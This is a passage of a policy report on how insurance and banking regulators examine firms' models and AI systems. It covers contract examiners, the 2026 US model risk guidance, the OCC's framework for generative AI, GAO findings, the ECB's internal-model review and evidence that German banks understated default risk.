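Delaware relies on contractors more than any other state. In 2020, it employed no financial examiners or actuaries but had 32 financial examiners and 24 actuaries under contract. It also employed two market conduct examiners and had 13 more under contract. The Delaware Department of Insurance completed 31 financial examinations in 2022 and had 34 more in progress, according to its *2022 Year-End Data Released By The Department of Insurance* (2023).

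Nationally, contractors made up about 16% of examiners and 22% of actuaries in 2020. Total contract staff had fallen by 11.5% since 2016. AgentSync's *5 Key Findings from the NAIC Insurance Department Resources Report*, a software company's summary of the next edition of that report, gives a further fall of 6.1% in 2021. States were not outsourcing more of their work in those years. The AI questionnaire came later, and it may create demand for skills that few departments have.

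The legal basis is usually a state version of the NAIC's model law on examinations, which lets a commissioner retain independent actuaries, accountants, lawyers and other specialists as examiners. The insurer under examination pays their reasonable cost. These specialists work under the commissioner's authority, and the commissioner decides what to do about their findings.

This arrangement suits a small insurance department like Wyoming's, which in 2020 had 26 employees and no actuaries on staff, though it had four under contract. A full-time AI specialist there might have little to do between examinations. Because the insurer pays, the department also doesn't need money from the legislature for each job. A specialist who charged $300 an hour and spent 200 hours on a claims model would bill $60,000, more than Oklahoma's top salary for an actuary in 2020. A large insurer could pay that several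 times a year, but few small departments could do so from their own budgets.

The same billing method weakens control over costs. A contractor who charges by the hour earns more when the review takes longer, and the commissioner approves the hours but the insurer pays for them. The insurer may hesitate to dispute an invoice from its regulator's examiner. A department can limit the problem by agreeing on the scope and a maximum fee in advance, provided that someone there knows how long the work should take.

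Independence is the more serious concern, since a contractor may also want work from insurers. The model law bars a commissioner from appointing an examiner who has a conflict of interest, is affiliated with the insurer's management or has a financial stake in the company. But it lets commissioners retain independent actuaries, accountants and similar professionals even if insurers sometimes employ them too. Without that exception, states might find nobody qualified, and because AI specialists are so scarce, a commissioner may have to use it often.

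The regulator does, however, choose the contract examiners, an important protection that New York City's bias auditors lack. In field experiments in other industries, auditors reported more truthfully when the firm they audited no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that this protection matters. Contract examiners fall between those two arrangements, because the insurer pays them but does not choose them.

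In August 2025, the NAIC proposed new guidelines on how states should oversee contractors, avoid conflicts of interest and protect confidential information, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' newsletter *August 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2025). The guidelines would be part of the accreditation programme, in which the NAIC checks the quality of each state's financial regulation so that other states can rely on it. The programme concerns insurers' solvency, so the guidelines would do little for market conduct examinations. In spring 2026, the NAIC created a working group to modernise market conduct regulation, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026).

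Insurance departments need their own expertise as well as rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. An official with no training in statistics can check a contractor's hours and client list but has to trust the contractor's conclusions. The NAIC's proposed budget for 2027 includes online training and credentials for examiners, developed with the Society of Financial Examiners, a professional body. A short course could help an accountant question a contractor's report, though it will not provide the skills of a data scientist.

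### Models that the insurer did not build

Both the shared team and a contract examiner normally get their information from the insurer, which may not have it. An auto insurer might buy a score that predicts accidents from driving data, but not receive the formula or the data behind it. The NAIC's checklists include questions about how the insurer checked the accuracy of outside data and why it thinks the data is useful. The insurer may truthfully answer that it compared the scores with its own claims and found that they predicted losses. That answer is useful, but it does not show how the vendor arrived at the score or whether the score works equally well for every group of drivers.

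Pooling reviews makes particular sense for vendors' models, because a faulty score can affect customers of every insurer that buys it, and one good review can help every state where those insurers do business. The NAIC team accepts them for review for this reason, if the vendor has a wide enough reach. A state acting alone might examine the same score several times, once for each insurer that files it.

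The NAIC's proposed registration scheme would let regulators deal with vendors directly. Its Third-Party Data and Models Working Group released a draft in December 2025, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2025), a law firm's account of the autumn meeting. By March 2026, the plan covered certain vendors whose products insurers use in operations that directly affect consumers. The group was considering industry comments that might narrow the conditions for registration, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). It still intended regulators to both register and review vendors.

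The version the group released for comment in August covered vendors whose data and models insurers use in property and casualty pricing and underwriting, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2026). Starting with pricing is reasonable, because insurers already file their pricing models in many states and the NAIC team knows how to review them. But that version leaves out claims, as well as life and health insurance. A vendor's program that estimates car repair costs from photographs could lead insurers to underpay thousands of drivers without coming under the framework. To examine it, a regulator would still have to go through the insurer and depend on whatever audit rights the insurer had negotiated.

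## US bank examiners and the models banks use

American bank supervisors have had guidance on credit-scoring models since 1997, and they can directly examine many vendors that insurance regulators can reach only through insurers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) oversees credit unions, which are member-owned lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks whether banks with more than $10 billion in assets obey consumer law.

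State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when reviewing a bank's AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

In a broad examination, examiners may look at a bank's fraud detector when they review its information technology, and at a lending model when they review its financial soundness or treatment of borrowers. They usually start with the bank's own system for managing its models, even at the largest banks, where some supervisors follow a single institution all year.

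### A credit model under the 2011 guidance

Model risk management is the practice by which a bank lists, validates and monitors its models. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on it in April 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted that guidance in 2017. The agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, but the new version keeps the main steps.

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. The developers document the model's purpose, the data they used, the methods they tried and the conditions under which it may fail. The bank then records the model in its inventory, with an owner, approved uses and a risk rating. The rating depends on how complicated the model is and how much lending relies on it, and it largely determines how closely anyone examines the model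 afterwards.

Next, validators who neither built the model nor use it try to find fault with it. Supervisors call this "effective challenge", and it requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. The validators ask whether the design makes sense, for example whether the developers trained the model only on years when few people lost their jobs. They run it on loans the developers held back from training, compare it with a simpler model, and check its predictions against actual defaults. If they find a weakness, the developers must fix it or the bank must limit how it uses the model.

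Once the model is in use, bank staff compare defaults with predictions and track changes in the mix of applicants and how often loan officers override the score. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year.

The examiner arrives after most of this work and reads the records it produced.

| Step | What the examiner usually reads | What the examiner seldom does again |
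|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The list of models, their ratings and the rules for rating them | Search the bank's systems for unlisted models |
| Development | The stated purpose, data sources and test results | Rebuild the model from loan records |
| Validation | The validators' report and the findings still open | Run the validators' tests |
| Monitoring | Periodic reports, breaches of limits and committee minutes | Compare predictions with repayments |

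An examiner can ask for the data and code behind any of these documents, and the agencies employ economists who could analyse them. The Federal Reserve also runs annual stress tests, in which it uses its own models and detailed loan data from the largest banks to estimate their losses in a severe recession. This gives it an independent view of a bank's loans but does not check the model the bank used to approve them. The European Central Bank goes further and reviews certain models itself before large banks may use them to calculate their capital requirements.

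Fair-lending examiners do a form of outcome testing when they compare a bank's decisions on similar applicants. In July 2025, however, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which means unequal results from a policy that appears neutral. This matters especially for models, because they can produce unequal results through ordinary variables without anyone intending it.

### The 2026 revision

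The three agencies issued the replacement on April 17, 2026. They also withdrew the OCC's examination booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), our bank would still keep an inventory of its models, validate its credit model and monitor the results, but it would have more freedom over how and when to do so.

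The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had set no size threshold in 2011, and the FDIC had set one of $1 billion. The revised text sets no fixed schedule for reviews, and it allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validating it, if the bank suitably limits that use. The agencies also give more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' place in the organisation. That is reasonable, since a separate department can produce a poor report, but an examiner can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a statistical test.

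The biggest change is the agencies' statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank only superficially validated a profitable credit model may therefore have to explain why this endangers the bank, which is hard to do before the loans go bad.

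In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC also issued a joint rule on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that a bank must correct. According to OCC (2026), the rule was meant to focus supervisors on the most significant risks and give banks more certainty. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators have limited time and need to set priorities, but problems with models often start small, and a bank can fix a weak validation far more cheaply than a portfolio of bad loans.

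### Generative AI and the OCC's framework

A footnote in the April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage the risks of these systems under general supervisory expectations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

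The exclusion came at an awkward time, because the OCC had written in its spring risk report that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC also listed weak explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems. By June, regulators were questioning banks about their AI in writing and in conversation but were not yet telling them what to do, according to sources cited in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

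Some of the urgency came from cybersecurity. In a May speech, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, as an example of how quickly AI was changing (Federal Reserve, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

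On November 4, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title comes from an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence and their future potential. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that ordinary models stay under the April guidance.

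A single loan can involve both documents. Suppose our bank gives its loan officers a generative assistant that reads applicants' bank statements and summarises their income, which the officers then enter into the credit model. The model falls under the April guidance and the assistant under the November framework. If the assistant overlooks income from a second job, the model may misstate the applicant's credit risk even though the model itself is sound.

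An examiner reviewing the assistant would start with its purpose, the data it can reach and the actions it may take, then ask what happens if it is wrong, who checks its output, and how the bank would switch it off. The framework has sixteen such components. It distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene. Monitoring works only if that person has enough time and information to notice a problem, so an examiner should ask how many cases each monitor watches.

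OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge an AI system by the consequences of failure, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts (also reported in Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). This is a good rule for an agency with few specialists, because an examiner can find out what a system is allowed to do without understanding how it works. But two agents with the same permissions may make very different numbers of mistakes, and only testing will show the difference.

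The framework sets no enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of its components describe what a bank "may" do. Banks still typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder noted, and the OCC plans to update it regularly. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask than they had in April, but a bank does not break any rule by answering them poorly.

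### What GAO found in 2025

GAO carried out the broadest public study of this supervision between November 2023 and May 2025. Its staff reviewed laws, guidance, training records and the regulators' lists of their own AI systems. They interviewed seven federal financial regulators, six industry groups, three consumer and investor groups, five research and consulting organisations, four banks and credit unions, and three technology providers. They also compared the bank regulators' 2011 guidance, which covered every type of model, with a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework for managing AI risk, and found that the two generally agreed.

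GAO cautioned that its interviews do not represent all companies that use AI in finance. Its method was also better suited to finding gaps in regulators' powers and guidance than to measuring how well examiners judge models. Measuring that would require re-examining models the examiners had already reviewed.

The study's most useful evidence on that point is the OCC's review of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many had satisfactory controls, and the OCC issued no matters requiring attention. But some banks had rated their AI models as low risk, which meant less frequent evaluation and looser governance. Some risk assessments did not explicitly cover problems particular to AI, and all seven banks gave limited information about their efforts to check for bias. The low ratings are worrying because each later step depends on them, so a bank that puts a model in the wrong category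 can follow its validation policy perfectly and still barely examine the model.

The OCC had issued a total of 17 AI-related matters requiring attention since fiscal year 2020. This could mean either that banks manage AI well or that examiners seldom look closely.

The CFPB approached the problem from the customer's side. It had taken six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020, including one in 2022 against a large bank whose automated fraud detector unlawfully froze accounts. A regulator can learn of wrongly frozen accounts from complaints, because customers know when they cannot access their money, but a rejected borrower usually cannot tell that a model made a mistake.

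Lenders must give specific reasons when they deny credit, and some firms asked regulators to clarify how this applies to AI. Examiners can use this duty as a simple test by picking 20 rejected applications and asking the bank to show how the model led to the reasons in each denial letter. A bank that cannot do so has a legal problem, even if its validation report is good.

### Credit unions and their vendors

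GAO found two gaps in the NCUA's model guidance, which was last updated in October 2016. The guidance covers only models of interest rate risk, though credit unions increasingly use models to approve loans and detect fraud. It also gives little detail on how to validate the interest rate models. NCUA examiners may consult the bank regulators' guidance as a best practice, but since April that guidance has been aimed at institutions with over $30 billion in assets, a size that very few credit unions reach.

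The NCUA has still caught some problems. It sent a formal letter to one credit union over an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly without usual steps such as verifying income. An examiner could notice the missing steps without detailed guidance on models, but it would be harder to notice that a programme systematically misread the incomes of self-employed people.

GAO recommended that the NCUA write broader and more detailed model guidance, and the agency generally agreed. In March 2026, the NCUA reported that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO replied that the page may help credit unions adopt AI but is not detailed guidance on managing models, and kept the recommendation open.

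The NCUA also lacks the bank regulators' authority over vendors. If twelve credit unions buy the same loan-scoring service, NCUA examiners can ask each of them what it knows about the score, which may be only what the vendor's sales document says, but they cannot require the vendor to explain it.

GAO repeated its 2015 request that Congress give the NCUA authority to inspect vendors. The NCUA's chairman warned that this might leave credit unions with fewer and worse services and create financial and operational risks for them. Small customers have less bargaining power, and a vendor might drop them if inspections cost too much. But vendors that also sell to banks already face inspection, and a single review of a widely used product would save work, as it does in insurance.

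Legal power over vendors does not guarantee useful access, even for the bank regulators. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still calls for the bank to understand the design and development data and to monitor the results. Google's *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance* argues that banks need enough documentation to use and validate a model, but that disclosing its code is unnecessary and would discourage companies from selling their best technology. Google sells AI to banks, so it has an interest in limiting disclosure. It is partly right, because a bank can compare a vendor's scores with actual defaults without seeing any code. If the scores stop predicting defaults, though, the bank may be unable to tell whether its customers or the vendor's model changed.

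### Fewer supervisors

Regulators told GAO that they were training and hiring knowledgeable staff, and several had set up AI working groups. GAO did not report how many of their employees could test a model. Staffing at the regulators has generally fallen since then.

The FDIC announced plans in April 2025 to cut about 1,250 jobs, or a fifth of its workforce. The NCUA lost roughly the same proportion that year, mostly through voluntary departures. In October, Bowman told the Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington that it would shrink by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to around 350, by the end of 2026. That plan did not cover the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the system's examiners. The CFPB tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees in April 2025, and their union fought the decision in court.

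These are mostly plans, and they do not show how many data scientists left. An agency could in principle keep its specialists while cutting general staff, but the people who leave voluntarily tend to be those who can most easily find other work, and that group surely includes AI specialists.

Staff shortages hampered the FDIC's examinations of Signature Bank, which failed in 2023. The FDIC found in its own review that, since 2020, an average of about 40% of the posts for supervising large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners finished some reviews late and never completed others. Signature failed because depositors withdrew their money, not because of AI, but examiners who cannot finish reviewing a bank's cash are unlikely to have time to rebuild the bank's credit model.

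### Whether checking the bank's controls is enough

If supervisors cannot test many models, they might do better to concentrate on how banks govern them. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a version of this view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), arguing that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

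One argument for relying on a bank's own controls is the amount of work needed to rebuild its models. If a large bank has 1,000 models and two specialists need six weeks to rebuild each one, rebuilding them all would take 12,000 person-weeks, or 250 people for a year of 48 working weeks. Many of the models would have changed by then. A bank with good validators can check its models continuously. It knows its products, has the data, and loses money when a credit model underestimates defaults. The bank might also feel less responsible for its models if a regulator tested and approved each one.

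This argument is strongest for the bank's own losses. A model that wrongly rejects good borrowers costs the bank some profit, but the bank doesn't see the loss because nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank therefore has less reason to look for those errors than for bad loans, and the rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

A well-documented model can still be wrong, even when the bank has every reason to get the answer right. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase began using a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, after its model review group had approved it. A task force appointed by the bank later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had intended to divide by their average. The error halved the result and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost about $6 billion on the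 portfolio that year, though the spreadsheet was only one of several causes.

The 2011 guidance was already in force. The review group had noticed that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, so an examiner who read its report closely might have asked for more. But only someone who opened the spreadsheet and checked the formula could have found the error.

A credit model can also pass a correct test and still be wrong. Suppose our bank makes 50,000 loans and the model gives every borrower a 4% chance of default. After two years, 2,000 borrowers have defaulted, as predicted, and the monitoring report shows no problem. But 400 of the 5,000 borrowers with irregular incomes defaulted, or 8%, compared with 1,600 of the other 45,000, or about 3.6%. The report misses this because the model's underestimate for the first group cancels out its overestimate for the second.

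The model makes loans to people with irregular incomes look safer than they are, so the bank may offer them better terms than its competitors do and attract more of them. If it lends to 25,000 such borrowers the next time, and still to 45,000 others, it should expect

25,000 × 8% + 1,600 = 3,600 defaults

when the model predicts 4% of 70,000, or 2,800. The bank's monitoring will eventually reveal this, but only after it has made the loans. An examiner with the original loan file could have found the problem earlier by splitting the results by type of income. This takes a few minutes once the data is clean, and it doesn't require the model's code.

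Process review also depends on firms accurately describing what they do. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission examined how about 30 investment advisers disclosed and governed their AI. Its officials told GAO that most lacked comprehensive policies and several had misrepresented their use of AI. Large banks are supervised much more closely than investment advisers, so a smaller proportion of them may misrepresent their use of AI. But an examiner who reads only policies would have trouble identifying the ones that do.

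An opinion article in American Banker proposes regulating the outcomes of AI more than the models, partly because detailed requirements raise costs and slow innovation. This approach would reduce the need for regulators to understand every method banks use, though they would still need clean data.

The best approach is probably to review controls everywhere and test a few models each year, choosing some at random and others because they affect many people or have suspiciously low risk ratings. Banks would have a reason to validate all their models properly because they couldn't predict which ones examiners would check. This would take far fewer than 250 people, but more specialists than reviewing documents alone.

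Testing matters more for generative AI because its validation methods are less settled. A bank can eventually check a credit score against whether the borrower repaid, but a summary can be wrong in many ways, and no later event may reveal the error. The vendor may also update the system between reviews. Examiners can test the bank's income assistant without seeing inside it. They could give it 200 old statements for which the bank has verified the income. If the assistant misreads 2% of statements at random, there is a more than 98% chance that it will make at least one mistake in the test. However, a test this small could easily miss an error that affects one applicant in a thousand.

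### Regulators' own AI tools

AI might make up for some of the missing staff. Federal Reserve examiners use it to search the documents they collect from a bank, which they used to go through by hand. There are usually between 100 and more than 1,000 documents, some over 100 pages long. Officials told GAO that the tool leaves examiners more time for complex work. The NCUA uses AI to predict the figures in credit unions' quarterly reports, and asks the credit union to check any reported figures that fall outside the expected range.

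As of December 2024, none of the regulators used generative AI for supervision, and those that used other AI told GAO that it informed staff decisions but did not make them. The OCC planned to use generative AI to help examiners find relevant guidance and assess banks' documents. By November 2026, the OCC had used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, and a person had reviewed and approved the text.

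Search tools save reading time, but they do not make the documents more reliable. If the bank's validators overlooked borrowers with irregular incomes, a program's summary of their report will omit them too. The program might show that the report has no results by type of income, but only if an examiner thinks to ask.

Tools that work on loan data would help more. The FDIC planned to use AI to extract information from credit reports for fair-lending examiners. Collecting that information takes much of the time in an outcome test, so the tool could let the same team test more banks. A coding assistant could help an economist rebuild a bank's credit model in days instead of weeks. Staff would still have to choose the right comparison, notice when the program had misread a field, and defend the result against the bank's own experts. Regulators should avoid depending entirely on the vendors that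 supply the banks, because an examiner's AI tool might misread a bank statement in the same way as the lender's.

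## The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models

US bank examiners mostly read what a bank's own validators have written. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went further. Between 2017 and 2019, it sent teams into 65 banks to test the data and calculations behind their models. It had begun planning the project in 2016. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the project was the largest its banking supervisors had ever run.

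Many of the models were scoring formulas that ranked borrowers by factors such as missed payments and financial accounts, and most would not now be called AI. Among the models for large companies and other borrowers that seldom default, about a quarter imitated the grades of outside rating agencies, and 16% ranked borrowers entirely by expert judgement. But the supervisors faced the same problem as a regulator auditing AI, because they had to decide whether a firm's predictions were right when the firm had built the model, held the data and stood to gain from a particular answer.

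### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Shareholders usually want the bank to use less of it, because each euro of capital then earns more. Under the international Basel rules, a bank can ask its supervisor for permission to estimate the risk of its loans with its own models, and those estimates determine how much capital it needs. The formula for a mortgage is

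capital = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD]

- "Capital" is the share of the loan that the bank must fund with shareholders' money.
- PD, the probability of default, is the estimated chance that the borrower will default within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank would lose if that happened.
- R is the correlation between borrowers, or how far they tend to get into trouble together. The rules set it at 0.15 for mortgages.
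- N converts a point on the standard normal curve into the probability of a result below it, and N⁻¹ does the reverse.
- 0.999 means that the capital should be enough in all but the worst year in a thousand.

Suppose a bank estimates a 1% probability of default and a 20% loss given default. N⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and √0.15 × N⁻¹(0.999) is 1.20. Dividing their sum, −1.13, by √0.85 gives about −1.23, and N(−1.23) is about 11%. So if 1% of borrowers default in an average year, the formula allows for 11% in a very bad one. It then subtracts the average 1%, which the bank should cover from ordinary income and provisions. Multiplying the remaining 10% by the 20% loss gives capital of 2% of the loan.

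Supervisors usually express this as a risk weight. Because the basic requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the risk weight is the capital divided by 8%, or about 25% here. If the bank's model puts the probability of default at 0.5% instead, the risk weight falls to about 16%, even though the borrowers are no safer. On €10 billion of such mortgages, the bank would need about €125 million of capital instead of €200 million.

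A low estimate of the loss given default works even more simply, since halving it halves the capital.

### One investigation

The ECB could not test every credit model, so it chose those that covered the most lending or had raised doubts in earlier checks. For each review, it appointed a head of mission, who had to work for the ECB or a national supervisor, and sent the bank a standard request for data. The review team then collected the documents on how the bank had built and validated the model, and checked that the data was good enough for testing.

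The team then spends about 14 weeks at the bank. It runs the same tests as every other team, interviews staff and has them walk through their procedures. It checks whether the model separates good borrowers from bad ones, whether predicted defaults match actual defaults, and whether the bank has left loans out of its records.

Some of the faults the teams found were elementary. The rules require a long-run average of yearly default rates, and the ECB illustrates a common error with the example of a growing bank. In year one, 25 of its 500 borrowers default, or 5%. By year seven it has 2,400 borrowers and 55 defaults, or 2.3%. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Several banks instead pooled the years and divided all their defaults by all their borrowers. In this example that gives 2.7%, because the later years had more borrowers and lower default rates. In the mortgage formula above,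 that mistake would lower the risk weight from about 50% to 47%.

The choice of years can matter much more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% if the bank uses data from 2005 to 2017, but 0.8% if the data start in 2013, after the financial crisis. To catch this, an inspector needs the yearly figures and the confidence to reject the bank's explanation.

After the team drafts its report, a specialist from the ECB or another country's supervisor checks it, so that similar faults lead to similar findings. This check also makes it harder for national officials to treat their own country's banks leniently. The bank discusses the findings at an exit meeting and can comment in writing. The process took about 30 weeks on average, not counting the ECB's legally binding decision at the end.

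The decision sets deadlines for repairs, often 12 to 18 months away. If the model understates risk, the ECB can also limit its use in the meantime, for example by making the bank multiply its default estimates by 1.2. A mortgage with an estimated default probability of 1% would then have a risk weight of about 28% instead of 25%.

### The staff it took

| Type of model | Investigations | Supervisors' own staff per team | Outside staff per team |
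|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Loans to larger companies and banks | 76 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Market risk (losses from price changes) | 31 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Counterparty risk (a trading partner's default) | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

An average team thus had almost nine people. If every team member stayed for the full 14 weeks, the on-site work took about 24,000 person-weeks, or 500 people working for a year. This excludes preparation, the checks on each report and the binding decisions. The ECB gives no total cost, but says that on-site investigations typically take a lot of time, effort and money.

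Outside staff, mainly consultants, filled a little over a third of the places on the review. They were more prominent in the reviews of data and computer systems, the part of the work closest to auditing AI. The ECB was short of model inspectors even before the project began, and it also moved people from other kinds of inspection.

The ECB chose the consultants and signed their contracts, which gave it more control than a regulator has when a bank hires the consultant. But consultancies also sell advice to banks, and a firm that has helped find thousands of faults knows which repairs banks will soon need to pay for. The contracts therefore required firms to keep their teams separate and to wait before taking related work. ECB staff also checked for conflicts of interest before assigning a firm to a bank.

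The shortage continued after the project ended. Banks must ask permission for major changes to their models, so each fault that inspectors found could lead to another request to review. The ECB responded by planning lighter reviews for less important models and encouraging banks to simplify or give up some of the others.

### What the teams found

The review produced more than 5,800 findings, and the ECB rated about 30% of them as severe. Investigations of models for households and small firms averaged 24 findings each, plus five on data quality. Two thirds of these investigations produced at least one severe finding on the probability of default. Of those that examined loss given default, 95% produced at least one severe finding on it.

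Many of the problems concerned records more than mathematics. In 92% of the investigations of household and small-firm models, the team found weaknesses in how the bank managed its data. About a third of these banks' loss models could not link a restructured loan to the original, so the bank could not properly trace its losses. For loans to larger borrowers, where defaults are rare, many banks used outside data. In 57% of those cases, the bank had checked inadequately or not at all whether the data was representative of its own customers.

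The ECB's corrections and the model changes it approved during the review were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or €275 billion. An 8% capital requirement on that increase is about €22 billion. The ECB (2021) explained in a press release that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

The 12% is an inexact measure of how far the banks had understated their risks. The ECB's limits on faulty models were meant to push capital up, and where it could not measure an error, it sometimes imposed a standard minimum. Some of the findings also arose from rules that were unclear or interpreted differently from country to country. But the estimate leaves out the effect of repairs that banks had yet to make. It also leaves out banks that improved or stopped using their models because they knew inspectors were coming.

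The ECB still let banks use their models, in many cases with limits. It wrote that once banks had corrected the faults, "there should be no doubt as to the reliability of these models". That is too confident, since supervisors had also approved these models before the review.

### Documents compared with data

As part of the same project, the ECB reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. This was close to a process review, based on questionnaires, documents and short visits. It identified 639 departures from the ECB's expectations but led to only 45 findings that a bank had broken existing rules. Few banks had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk, and almost half had missing or incomplete standards for documenting models.

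The document review and the on-site investigations covered different subjects, and their findings were not equally serious. A missing policy, for example, is not equivalent to a wrong default rate. Comparing the number of findings therefore does not show how much better testing is. But the ECB concluded that on-site investigation was the most effective way to detect weaknesses in models. It also believed that governance usually affected banks' capital figures less than their modelling choices did, though it acknowledged that it could not demonstrate this. The ECB had some reason to praise inspections after spending years on them, but the wrong averages support its view, because a document could describe the calculation as a "long-run average" without revealing which average the bank had used.

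### Approved models that understated risk

The best evidence on what supervisory approval had achieved before the ECB's review comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the Journal of Finance in 2022, examines what happened after German banks began using their own models to set capital in 2007. Behn worked at the ECB, but the paper does not represent the ECB's views.

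Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45, mostly the largest, chose the new approach. Each had to move its loans to it one portfolio at a time, after a supervisor had approved the model for that portfolio. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its default estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it reported estimates for both.

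Suppose two banks lend to the same engineering company in the same year. Both must estimate the chance that the company will default within a year. Their estimates should be similar, but only one bank can hold less capital by giving a low estimate. Behn and colleagues made this kind of comparison using central bank records of large loans from 2008 to 2012, and found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital.

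In every year of the study, companies whose loans were covered by approved models defaulted more often than the models predicted. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the same banks' default estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The gap was widest among the loans that looked safest. The banks reported an average default probability of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted.

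| Reported probability of default | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported estimates | Capital from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks had the most to gain on the safest loans, because the capital formula is steepest there. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The 76% may be somewhat too high for normal times, since the period included a recession. It also cannot be compared directly with the ECB's 12%, which covers many countries and types of loan.

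### Did the banks know?

A recession alone does not explain the results, because the gap persisted through the recovery and did not appear in the same banks' other loans. Behn and colleagues also considered whether competition for borrowers could explain the gap. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer the best terms and win the loan, so approved models would look too optimistic even if every bank had been honest.

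This is probably not the full explanation, because the banks charged higher interest on loans under the approved models, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the others. The difference remained when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. The banks apparently knew that these loans were riskier than they had reported. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

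The pattern also fits the banks' incentives. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower, as did banks that relied more on lending for income. The largest of the 45 banks, though, understated this estimate less than the others. The researchers do not allege fraud, and the evidence would not support such a charge. A loan officer can lower an estimate without touching the model by leaving out a worrying conversation with a borrower.

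Behn and colleagues say that studies by Plosser and Santos, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, and by Berg and Koziol confirm their findings in different settings. The ECB's review is further evidence that supervisors had approved models with serious errors, although it did not investigate whether banks had made the errors deliberately.

### Why approval missed it

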